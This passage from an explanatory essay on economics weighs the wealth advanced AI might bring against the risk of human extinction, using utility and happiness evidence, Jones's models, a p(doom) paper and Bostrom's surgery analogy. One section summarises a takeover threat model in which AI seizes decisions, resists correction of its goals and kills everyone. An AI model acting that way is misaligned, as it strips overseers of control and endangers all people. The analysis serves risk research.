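where u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts a year's utility into money at the value of the last dollar. If every dollar did as much good as the last, a year of life would be worth exactly the year's consumption. At today's level both c and u′(c) equal 1, so v and u are the same number, 6.

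Once people are 55 times richer, a year of life would be worth 10 years' consumption under logarithmic utility but 384 if γ is 2. The second figure is 64 times its starting value, but utility has risen only from 6 to 6.98. The figure is so high because extra money now adds so little to utility that people would give up enormous sums to live a little longer.

The figure of $10 million is uncertain, because people may misjudge small risks, and some take dangerous jobs because they have no better option. If the true ratio were 3 instead of 6, with a γ of 2, infinite wealth would raise utility from 3 to 4, a gain of a third rather than a sixth.

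### Income and happiness today

The value of great wealth depends mostly on γ, and we can look for evidence about γ by asking people with different incomes how they feel. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth sent prompts to the phones of 33,391 employed Americans, typically three times a day for several weeks, and collected 1.7 million answers to the question "How do you feel right now?" In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), he reported that happiness rises steadily with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 a year as below it. This contradicted Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's 2010 claim that day-to-day happiness stops improving at around $75,000.

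Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three concluded that average happiness does keep rising as income grows. Happiness levels off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, whose remaining troubles may include some that money does not relieve, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, it rises faster above $100,000 than below.

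Even the levelling-off may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three psychologists took the $100,000 threshold from Kahneman's older study instead of estimating it. When Arslan let the curve take any shape, he found no clear flattening below $200,000, and there were few people to observe above that.

But the effect is small. Killingsworth and colleagues report that median happiness differs by only about five points on a 100-point scale between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, a nearly 17-fold difference in income. If the same trend continued, a 55-fold rise would add about seven points.

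It would also take the average American to about $2.2 million a year, and very few studies include people that rich. Killingsworth's self-published *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy groups of 49 and 2,129 people. The wealthy were substantially happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). The 49 people in the smaller group came from the 1983 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans and each had a fortune of over $125 million, as Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues explain in their own study of millionaires.

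These comparisons cannot show that the money caused the happiness, since cheerful people may earn more. Lotteries are better evidence because chance decides who wins. Donnelly and colleagues describe a study of 137 people who won about $200,000 on average. The winners suffered more mental stress in the year of the win, and two years later their wellbeing had improved slightly. But a prize of that size is tiny compared with the gains Drexler had in mind, and all the winners and millionaires lived among people who had much less.

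### Growth over time

If everyone gets richer together, it is better to compare the same country at different times. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people are happier than poorer people at any given moment, yet long-run growth did not seem to make Americans happier. This became known as the Easterlin paradox.

Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, tested whether happiness had risen more in countries where income grew faster. They compared each country's long-run trends in happiness and income, using international surveys that cover 67 countries in one data set and 123 in another, and found no significant relationship. By their estimates, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take 1,000 years to raise happiness by one point out of ten in the first data set, and 500 years in the second. A 55-fold rise in income is equivalent to about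 400 years of that extra growth, so it would add about 0.4 points by the first estimate or 0.8 by the second.

These results depend on which countries Easterlin and O'Connor included. They excluded Eastern European countries whose surveys began only after the economic collapse that followed communism, because happiness rises temporarily in any recovery. When they put those countries back, the relationship became positive and significant. It also became significant in the second data set when they accepted series of only ten years. Their largest estimate implies that gaining one point takes 100 years, which would make a 55-fold rise worth four points.

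Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) read the evidence differently. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, they tried several data sets and definitions of "basic needs" and found that wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income, with no sign of a level beyond which more income stops helping. According to Reason's *Can Money Buy Happiness?*, they also credited economic growth with nearly all the recent increase in world happiness, though the United States did not fit the pattern.

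The disagreement matters most for poor countries, where abundance should help most. In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) analysed surveys from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. They found that in poor countries income raises happiness both across countries and over time. In rich countries, income had no significant effect after they adjusted for health, social support and similar conditions. Keynes would have expected roughly this result, but the adjustment may hide some of the good that income does by paying for health and social support.

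In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) argues that growth doesn't reliably make poor countries happier, and that studies like this one capture short-run changes. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell, and in India it stagnated while the economy grew rapidly. But a country can grow quickly without feeding its poorest people. O'Connor also cites evidence that happiness is more likely to rise with growth when inequality is stable or falling.

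### From survey answers to utility

A flat trend in survey answers can mean that people adapt to better conditions until they feel no happier than before. It can also mean that they feel better but expect more of a life before they rate it seven out of ten, in which case the surveys miss a real improvement. The surveys also have a highest possible answer, so they could never show happiness rising without limit.

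Survey points are also hard to convert into utility because nobody knows which score marks a life barely worth living. Oparina and colleagues found that doubling one person's income adds about 0.3 of a point out of ten. At that rate, a 55-fold rise would add about 1.6 points. Americans average about 7.4, according to Reason. If the threshold for a life worth living is zero, the rise improves the average American's life by 22 percent. If it is five, the improvement is 67 percent, the same proportion as the rise from 6 to 10 under Jones's logarithmic curve. Two people who agree on every survey result could therefore still differ threefold on how much the wealth improves a life.

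### Estimates of γ

In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated γ directly from six happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries. Their estimate was 1.26, and the results from individual surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34.

Raj Chetty got a similar answer from working hours in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006). If extra money lost its value quickly, people would respond to higher wages by working much less. He used 33 sets of estimates of how people respond and found an average γ of about 1. With a γ above 2, workers would cut their hours more sharply than they did in any of the studies. This result fits the fact that the fifteen-hour week never arrived, though people would also keep working long hours if they were trying to keep up with their neighbours.

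Investors' choices suggest far more caution. In *The Equity Premium* (1985), Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard model could not explain the high historical return on American shares even with γ as high as 10. Most economists have taken this as a sign that the model is flawed, but it also shows that estimates of γ can differ greatly depending on which choices a researcher studies.

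With a γ of 1.26, utility would have a ceiling of about 9.8, but a 55-fold rise would still lift it from 6 to about 8.5, about halfway between the logarithmic result and the result for a γ of 2. Jones's contrast between 1 and 2 therefore leaves out the range where much of the evidence falls. All of these estimates come from incomes that people have actually had, so no data yet collected could rule out a γ that is close to 1 up to a few hundred thousand dollars a year and much higher beyond that.

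### New goods and free time

Someone could object that nobody would spend abundance on a hundred tonnes of grain, because people who get richer also buy things that did not exist before. In 1930, no sum of money could buy a video call with a grandchild on another continent. If new goods keep arriving, each can be very valuable at first, so a γ estimated from choices among today's goods may understate how useful great wealth would be.

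This is a good objection to extending any curve to 55 times today's consumption. But past growth also brought new goods, and the long-run surveys cover people who had them. In the United States, reported happiness did not rise between 1946 and 2014, although real incomes more than tripled and Americans acquired televisions, cheap air travel and the internet. Anyone who expects new goods to improve lives has to argue either that future goods will differ from past ones or that people now judge their lives by a higher standard.

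Free time is harder to dismiss. Utility in Jones's models depends only on consumption, so someone who consumes $40,000 a year and spends forty hours a week on tedious work has the same utility as someone who consumes as much and does as she likes. Abundance might free people from work they dislike, which would raise the ceiling on utility. If that freedom were worth half a unit of utility a year, it would add as much as doubling consumption does when γ is 2.

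Keynes was less sure that people would enjoy more leisure. He thought that most wealthy people without duties or ties had failed "disastrously" to find a good way to live, and he wrote of a general "nervous breakdown". According to O'Connor, Easterlin concluded from survey evidence that full employment makes people happier. But people who lose their jobs today also lose income and standing, so their unhappiness is a poor guide to a world in which no one needs a job. People could also use some of the gains from ordinary growth to work shorter hours, so the subtraction from step one applies here too.

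### Relative position

The other difficulty is that people want many things whose value depends on how they compare with what others have. Economists call these *positional* goods. No technology can give everyone a house in the best street or a place at the most selective school.

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first they would earn $50,000 a year and everyone else $25,000, and in the second they would earn $100,000 and everyone else $200,000. About half chose the first, accepting a lower income in order to earn more than others. Far fewer would accept less holiday time in order to have more than others. The question was hypothetical and the group unusual, but the answers suggest that if everyone had more of both, free time would keep more of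 its value than income would.

Clark, Frijters and Shields, in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, use relative position to explain the Easterlin paradox. In a simple version of the idea, happiness depends on

a × ln(own income) + b × ln(own income / average income).

When one person gets richer, both terms rise, so surveys that compare individuals measure a + b. When everyone becomes 55 times richer, the second term does not change, so the gain depends only on a. Oparina and colleagues estimate the combined effect at 0.4 points per unit of log income, whereas the lower estimate from Easterlin and O'Connor amounts to about 0.1 for whole countries. If both estimates were right and nothing else differed, three quarters of the benefit of a higher income would come from being ahead of other people, and universal abundance could not provide that part.

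Physical needs should be the exception, and some Chinese survey data suggest that they are. In *Income and Well-Being*, people with higher incomes were happier and more satisfied, and had fewer negative emotions. People in richer counties also had fewer negative emotions, but were no happier or more satisfied. The paper's explanation is that money protects people from hunger and cold, which hurt regardless of what anyone else has. The county figures do not show directly that food or warmth made the difference, but the pattern is what we would expect from Keynes's distinction.

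## Step three: work out how much risk the wealth would justify

Once we have a utility curve and a value for a year of life, we can calculate how much extinction risk a given amount of wealth would justify. Jones did this for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in final form as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His answers range from about 2 percent to almost 100 percent, depending mostly on γ.

### How long to run the machine

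Jones imagines an AI that people can switch on and later off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g of 10 percent a year, and each year there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption has multiplied by e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year forever. A social planner, an imaginary ruler who wants the highest expected total utility, decides how long to run the AI.

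The planner should keep the machine running for as long as another year adds more than it puts at risk. Another year adds g × c to consumption, and each unit of that is worth u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The cost is a probability δ of losing everything, or δ × u(c). The two are equal when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The machine should therefore run until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, which is ten years if δ is 1 percent. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption today, and the figure rises as people get richer, so the planner switches the machine on and stops it when the figure reaches ten.

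Under logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after a rise of just 57 percent. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent are:

| γ | Years of running | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
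| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so the planner never switches the machine on, whatever the value of γ. The decision changes when δ, the yearly risk, is about 1.7 percent. Under logarithmic utility, then, a small change in δ determines whether the planner takes a one-in-three gamble with human existence or no gamble at all, and nobody can measure δ anywhere near that precisely.

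The one-in-three gamble also gains the planner less than it seems to. A two-thirds chance of a utility of 10 has an expected value of 6.7. Safely doubling consumption would also raise utility from 6 to about 6.7, and growth of 2 percent a year doubles consumption in 35 years.

Logarithmic utility also implies, oddly, that the planner accepts more total risk when the yearly risk falls. If engineers cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the planner would run the machine for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk would rise to 50 percent. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 percent, because the planner responds to each improvement in safety by running the machine longer to get more growth. When γ is 2, the total never passes about 5.5 percent, whatever the yearly risk.

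Jones notes that poor people would accept more risk for the same growth, because a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to them. Someone living on $3 a day consumes about a thirty-seventh as much as the average American. Under logarithmic utility, a year of that person's life is worth about 2.4 years of their consumption, which would justify switching on a machine with a yearly risk of up to 4 percent. This assumes the machine's growth would reach the poor, which the record of ordinary growth gives reason to doubt.

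### One decision, made once

Jones's second model doesn't require a value for δ. The planner decides once whether to adopt the AI. If the planner adopts it, either everyone dies immediately or consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever. If the planner refuses, consumption grows at 2 percent a year. The acceptable-risk threshold is still 1 − B/A, but A and B are now total utility over time. Jones discounts later utility at an effective 2 percent a year. One percentage point is for impatience, after an allowance for births, and the other is for the 1 percent of people who die each year.

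The planner accepts a risk of up to 35 percent when γ is 1.01, which makes utility almost logarithmic. The limit falls to 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and to 1.9 percent when γ is 3. These limits are much higher if the AI also lengthens lives, but longer life is a different benefit from wealth.

Jones also considered an AI that makes consumption infinite on the first day. The limit then rises to 93 percent when γ is 1.01, but only to 7.1 percent when γ is 2 and 2.6 percent when γ is 3. At those higher values, 10 percent growth already brings people close to the ceiling on utility fairly quickly, so infinite wealth adds little. In slides from August 2025, Jones explained that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people at that level instead lack years in which to enjoy what they have.

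A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that this result follows from assuming that utility has a ceiling, which limits how much risk a wonderful future can justify. That is correct, and the happiness surveys cannot settle whether there is a ceiling. But assuming that utility is unbounded also determines the answer. With γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones calls this "unappealing", and few people would defend it.

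### Putting ordinary growth back

The second model includes ordinary growth, which the first leaves out. The figures below show the effect of that omission. They come from putting 2 percent growth into Jones's utility curves, with his discount rate of 2 percent, and are not his own. Readers can check them with a calculator.

The easiest method is to find the average utility of each future, giving later years less weight. In a stagnant world the average is 6. If consumption grows at a rate b and the discount rate is r, the average under logarithmic utility is 6 + b/r, which is 7 when both rates are 2 percent. When γ is 2, the average is 7 − r/(r + b), or 6.5 at the same rates.

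Suppose γ is 2 and the technology instantly makes everyone infinitely rich, raising utility to its ceiling of 7. Compared with a stagnant world, this justifies a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. Compared with a world that grows at 2 percent, it justifies up to 1 − 6.5/7, or about 7 percent, the same as in Jones's second model. Ordinary growth halves the limit because it would eventually provide half of the gain in utility anyway.

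Under logarithmic utility, a one-off 55-fold gain raises utility to 10. The highest risk this would justify is 40 percent compared with a stagnant world and 30 percent compared with a growing one. By coincidence, 30 percent is also the extinction risk that Joy cites from Leslie. If growth of 2 percent resumed after the gain, average utility would be 11 rather than 10, and the limit compared with a growing world would rise to 36 percent.

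| γ | 55 times richer, compared with stagnation | 55 times richer, compared with 2% growth | Infinitely rich, compared with stagnation | Infinitely rich, compared with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40% | 30% | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |
| 1.26 | 29% | 20% | 39% | 31% |
| 2 | 14% | 7% | 14% | 7% |
| 3 | 8% | 3% | 8% | 3% |

The row for 1.26 uses the estimate that Layard, Mayraz and Nickell drew from happiness surveys. If their figure holds for incomes far above any they studied, a 55-fold gain would justify a risk of about one in five, which is much closer to the logarithmic answer than to the cautious one. The justified risk would be far lower if growth brings little or no gain in happiness, as the long-run surveys found.

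The results also depend on the value of a year of life and the rate of ordinary growth. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, infinite wealth would justify a 12.5 percent risk rather than 7 percent when γ is 2. If narrow AI tools could raise ordinary growth to 4 percent, the hypothetical rate used earlier, the risk limits for a 55-fold gain would fall to 20 percent under logarithmic utility and about 5 percent when γ is 2.

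Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), an online summary and extension of Jones's paper, adds ordinary growth to the model with the off switch and spreads the risk over the years in which the machine runs. With almost logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent. With greater risk aversion, the planner no longer switches the machine on. Running it is less attractive because each year now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy the ordinary growth still to come.

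Houlden describes the effect of ordinary growth as modest overall, because it hardly changes the answer when the AI produces 30 percent annual growth. He also warns against taking the results literally. The effect is large in Jones's main example, though. Running the AI for four and a half years looked worthwhile when the alternative was stagnation, but no running time does when the alternative is 2 percent annual growth.

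A society may face this choice more than once. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) worries that a planner who keeps accepting large risks will eventually ruin everyone. Whether this happens depends on whether utility has a ceiling. Suppose the alternative is always stagnation and the planner accepts the largest risk that each gain would justify. Under logarithmic utility, the chance of surviving the first 55-fold gain is 6/10. The chance of surviving a second is 10/14, so the chance of surviving both is 6/14. In general, the chance of surviving the whole series is today's utility divided by the final utility. Under logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, this chance can fall as close to zero as you like. When γ is 2, utility cannot rise above 7, so the chance of survival cannot fall below 6/7, and even an endless series of gambles carries a total risk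 of at most about 14 percent.

### A limit below 1 percent

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion in their working paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something equally final.) They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. They argue that growth would explode only after an AI takeover, meaning that machines make the important decisions and people can no longer intervene. If people keep control, they argue, slow human decisions would hold the economy back, so growth would be somewhat faster than now, and AI would pose no existential risk.

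After a takeover, the outcome depends on the AI's goals. If they are compatible with human flourishing and remain open to correction as people learn more, the result is abundance for everyone, which the two economists call "cornucopia". If the goals are wrong from the start, humanity dies out immediately. If they are right at first but nobody can correct them later, humanity dies out after a delay.

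The paper describes several ways this could happen. The AI might pursue a goal unrelated to people and use up the energy and materials they need. It might aim for human consumption but define it in a way that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, or includes something lethal, such as a new drug. The side effects of rapid growth might build up until they kill everyone. Or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

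In the main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises annual growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner should build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner should build the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. The two results are equivalent, because at this discount rate everything after year 196 counts for about 0.28 percent of the future's value. If the danger keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never build the AI.

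Under logarithmic utility, the same planner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction, or the certain death of humanity after 42 years. With γ at 2, the planner would accept at most about a 1 in 90,000 risk of immediate extinction.

The limit of 0.28 percent is far below Jones's limit of 4.9 percent, even though γ is lower and the promised growth is three times as fast. The limits differ because the two models set utility to zero at different levels of consumption. Jones's curves make a year of life worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a γ of 1.5, people would already have 99.5 percent of the greatest possible utility, so more consumption could add almost nothing, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption.

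Hardly anyone behaves as if that were true. It implies that an American who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left to live would demand almost $70,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. The usual estimate is about $1,000. If we use Jones's value of a life-year in the same case, the limit rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. If we keep the paper's method but set subsistence at $3 a day and today's consumption at the American average, the limit is about 10 percent. Most of the apparent caution therefore comes from the starting point, and the paper is weaker evidence against the gamble than its headline figure suggests.

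### Comparing the limit with the real risk

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if somebody can tell whether the actual risk is above or below it. Jones does not claim to know the actual risk. He chose yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent, which he calls "completely made up", to show how the trade-off works. His second model leaves out the actual risk, so someone else has to supply it.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was above 10 percent. If γ is 2 and infinite wealth justifies a risk of about 7 percent, the 5 percent median supports building the AI but the 10 percent median does not. Under logarithmic utility, both medians are well below the 30 percent limit for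 a 55-fold gain.

These models also assume a level of danger rather than deriving it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones for assuming that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. A better account of those incentives could raise or lower the estimated danger.

The benefits are no easier to predict. Harsimony reworked Jones's second model for an AI that brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1 percent a year to 2. The acceptable risk was 52, 36 or 8 percent, depending on how much the planner valued a larger population. Harsimony questions the use of a model that depends on unknowable facts about the future, but concludes that it at least lets people compare approaches and reject those that seem too reckless.

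A less obvious mistake is to combine one person's estimate of the benefits with another's estimate of the danger. Jones warns that the benefits and the danger are correlated, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be able to kill everyone. He told Stanford's business school, where he teaches, that the world in which AI greatly speeds up innovation may also be the one in which the existential risks are real.

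Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out powerful or weak. Weak AI would add nothing and harm nobody. Powerful AI would kill everyone in 30 percent of cases and otherwise make everyone 55 times richer. The limit on acceptable risk applies to the futures where AI is powerful, because the wealth exists only in those futures. For someone with logarithmic utility, the limit is 30 percent, so the gamble only breaks even. Comparing that limit with the overall risk of 15 percent would wrongly make the gamble look excellent.

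The gap can be much larger than this. Growiec and Prettner write p(doom) as

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄,

where p₁ is the chance that such an AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that people cannot correct goals that began well. If all four are one half, the overall risk is about 19 percent. But abundance on their account requires a takeover, and the chance of extinction after a takeover is 75 percent.

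The same thing happens with very low estimates. To match the 0.38 percent attributed to "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, Growiec and Prettner set p₁ at 0.2 and the other three at 0.1. The risk after a takeover is then 19 percent, fifty times the overall figure and well above the 7 percent limit when γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner chose these component figures themselves, so they aren't evidence of what the forecasters believe. But with figures like these, a person can think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone and still have good reason to refuse the kind that would bring abundance.

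Correlation can also help the case for going ahead. If AI turns out to be weak, developing it will have done little harm. People might also learn whether AI is weak or powerful before they take the dangerous step. The calculation would then apply to that step, with better information about both the risk and the reward.

### Paying to reduce the risk

People who can make a technology safer should not accept a risk just because it is below the limit. The limit comes from comparing the risky technology with refusing it, but the best choice may be to spend some of the wealth on a safer version. When a year of life is worth six years of consumption, each percentage point of extinction risk is about as bad as permanently losing 6 percent of consumption, or roughly three years of ordinary growth. A safety measure that removed one point of risk would be worth buying if it cost less than that.

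Growiec and Prettner estimated how much consumption a planner would give up to reduce extinction risk after AI had taken over. They used logarithmic utility, which makes the planner more willing to gamble than the other cases they consider realistic, so their estimate is a lower bound. With growth of 30 percent a year, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. People would live on an eighth of their income, but it would grow so fast that they would return to their original consumption in about seven years. The result depends less on starting utility than the 0.28 percent limit does. With Jones's starting utility of 6, the planner would still give up about 80 percent.

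Jones asked the more practical question of how much Americans should spend now to reduce the risk from advanced AI if companies are going to build it anyway. He first estimates that, at $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. He concludes that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of output a year could be reasonable, provided the spending is effective. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4 percent of output, largely because they limited their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

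His model allows for the possibility that spending does not reduce the risk very effectively. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period, and no amount of spending could remove more than half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would reduce it from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output in each year of that period. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the figure falls to 8.3 percent.

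Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The initial risk ranged from zero to 2 percent, and the spending ranged from completely ineffective to almost completely effective. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because there was too little risk to remove or the spending did too little to remove it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of output. Jones gave no weight to people who are not yet alive in any of these calculations.

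The weak point is how effective the spending would be. In the forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), a commenter asks how much risk reduction each dollar buys. The commenter notes that many people who work on AI safety accuse others in the field of making the danger worse, and that a sudden $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. Jones's simulations include useless spending but not harmful spending, so they do not answer this objection. The objection is a good reason to increase budgets gradually and check the results. It also counts against justifying a risk now by relying on future safety work, which might not lower the risk.

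### Extinction as more than many deaths

All of these calculations count extinction only as a loss of utility. In Jones's first model, the number of people and the length of the future multiply both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so the limit would be the same for a village as for all of humanity. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases, but in the second, nine-tenths of humanity survives to have children, finish what the dead had started and remember them. Many people think this makes extinction far worse, and Jones agrees that their view could lead to lower limits.

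Growiec and Prettner offer a possible biological reason why people feel differently about risks to individuals and risks that a whole population shares. New births can replace individuals who die, but nothing can make up for the loss of everyone at once, so evolution should favour more caution about shared risks. Whether people are right to feel differently depends on what is lost when humanity ends, beyond the lives of the people who die.

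Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than these models assume can add a penalty. If extinction counts as −K instead of zero, the acceptable-risk threshold becomes

(A − B) / (A + K).

If K is 6, extinction is twice as great a loss from today's utility of 6. The limit for a 55-fold gain under logarithmic utility then falls from 30 percent to about 19 percent, and the limit for infinite wealth with γ at 2 falls from 7 percent to about 4 percent. A larger penalty lowers the limits further, but no finite penalty brings them to zero. Someone who believes that abundance could never justify even a tiny risk of extinction therefore has to reject weighing wealth against extinction risk at all.

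## Step four: count longer lives separately from wealth

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only about 7 percent, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. Longer life is different because someone with plenty to eat has no use for another hundred tonnes of grain but may well want another ten years, partly because they live comfortably. Kurzweil and More relied on this difference when they responded to Joy's remark about material needs by pointing to cancer and ageing.

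Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so Jones describes the two as "in the same units". Suppose ordinary causes kill 1 percent of people each year, and an AI cuts this to 0.5 percent but adds a 0.3 percent yearly risk of extinction. Each person's yearly risk of dying falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Someone who cares only about staying alive should welcome the AI, however quickly extra money loses its value. Humanity as a whole does much worse, because a yearly extinction risk of 0.3 percent adds up to about 26 percent over a century.

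### What falling mortality does to the limit

Jones added longer lives to his model of a single decision. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year and life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, the death rate halves and life expectancy doubles to 200. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept. The figures for longer lives alone come from putting halved mortality and ordinary 2 percent growth into Jones's formula, and are not in his paper.

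| γ | 10% growth only | Longer lives only | Both | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% | 27% |

The value of growth depends heavily on γ, but the value of longer lives hardly does. When γ is 2 or 3, a planner who accepts a one-in-four risk does so mostly for the extra years of life that better medicine would bring. Making everyone infinitely rich as well raises the acceptable risk by less than five percentage points.

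Doubling life expectancy justifies a maximum risk below 50 percent, because the planner discounts later years and the added years come late. In Jones's example without discounting, where the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the limit is 50 percent, since an even chance of twice as many years leaves the expected number unchanged.

Jones also tried giving the future more weight in the main model. If AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2, because extinction now destroys more value. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises from 30 to 91 percent. This is because he holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives the additional people almost full weight. The 91 percent figure therefore depends on endless extra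 population growth, though longer lives do matter more to a patient planner.

In Jones's model, halving mortality is also a bigger change than it sounds. The model gives people the same chance of dying at every age, so halving that chance doubles life expectancy, adding a hundred years. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult life, so a treatment that halved them at every age would make a 60-year-old about as safe as a 52-year-old is now, and would add about eight years to a life. For someone with 40 years left, eight more would justify a risk of about 17 percent, even without discounting. To double life expectancy, AI would have to slow ageing.

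### The surgery analogy

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped establish the study of existential risk, has built a similar argument almost entirely on longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether people now alive should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. He was responding partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day.

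Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease may expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. A bypass operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it adds many years in better health. The operation can therefore be a sensible risk for this patient, even though the same risk would be foolish for a healthy person.

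His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the age of the median person. He assumes that with it, medicine could restore everyone to youthful health and keep them there. About 0.07 percent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year in rich countries. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

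Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. Bostrom considers the 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. The exact number hardly matters, since a life expectancy of only 400 years would still give a limit of 90 percent.

The general version includes the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching is better for people now alive if

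risk < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop. With 60 years instead of 40 and no change in quality, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

### Where abundance enters

Material abundance can affect this formula only through q, the quality of a year. Wealth may also pay for medicine, but that benefit enters through the death rate. If abundance doubled the quality of life without lengthening it, that gain alone could justify up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

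On Jones's figures for a γ of 2, no amount of consumption can make life more than a sixth better, so the limit on acceptable risk is about 14 percent, the same as for infinite wealth compared with stagnation. Even under logarithmic utility, doubling the quality of life would require about 400 times today's consumption, or some $16 million a year for the average American.

The models differ because Bostrom chooses q directly, whereas Jones derives the value of a year from consumption. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a year can be better because of riches, but also because of youthful health, recovered abilities and the company of friends who would otherwise have died. The formula doesn't limit how good a year could be. Someone who expects life to become twice as good is probably thinking of health, freedom or free time, and should not credit the whole improvement to cheap goods.

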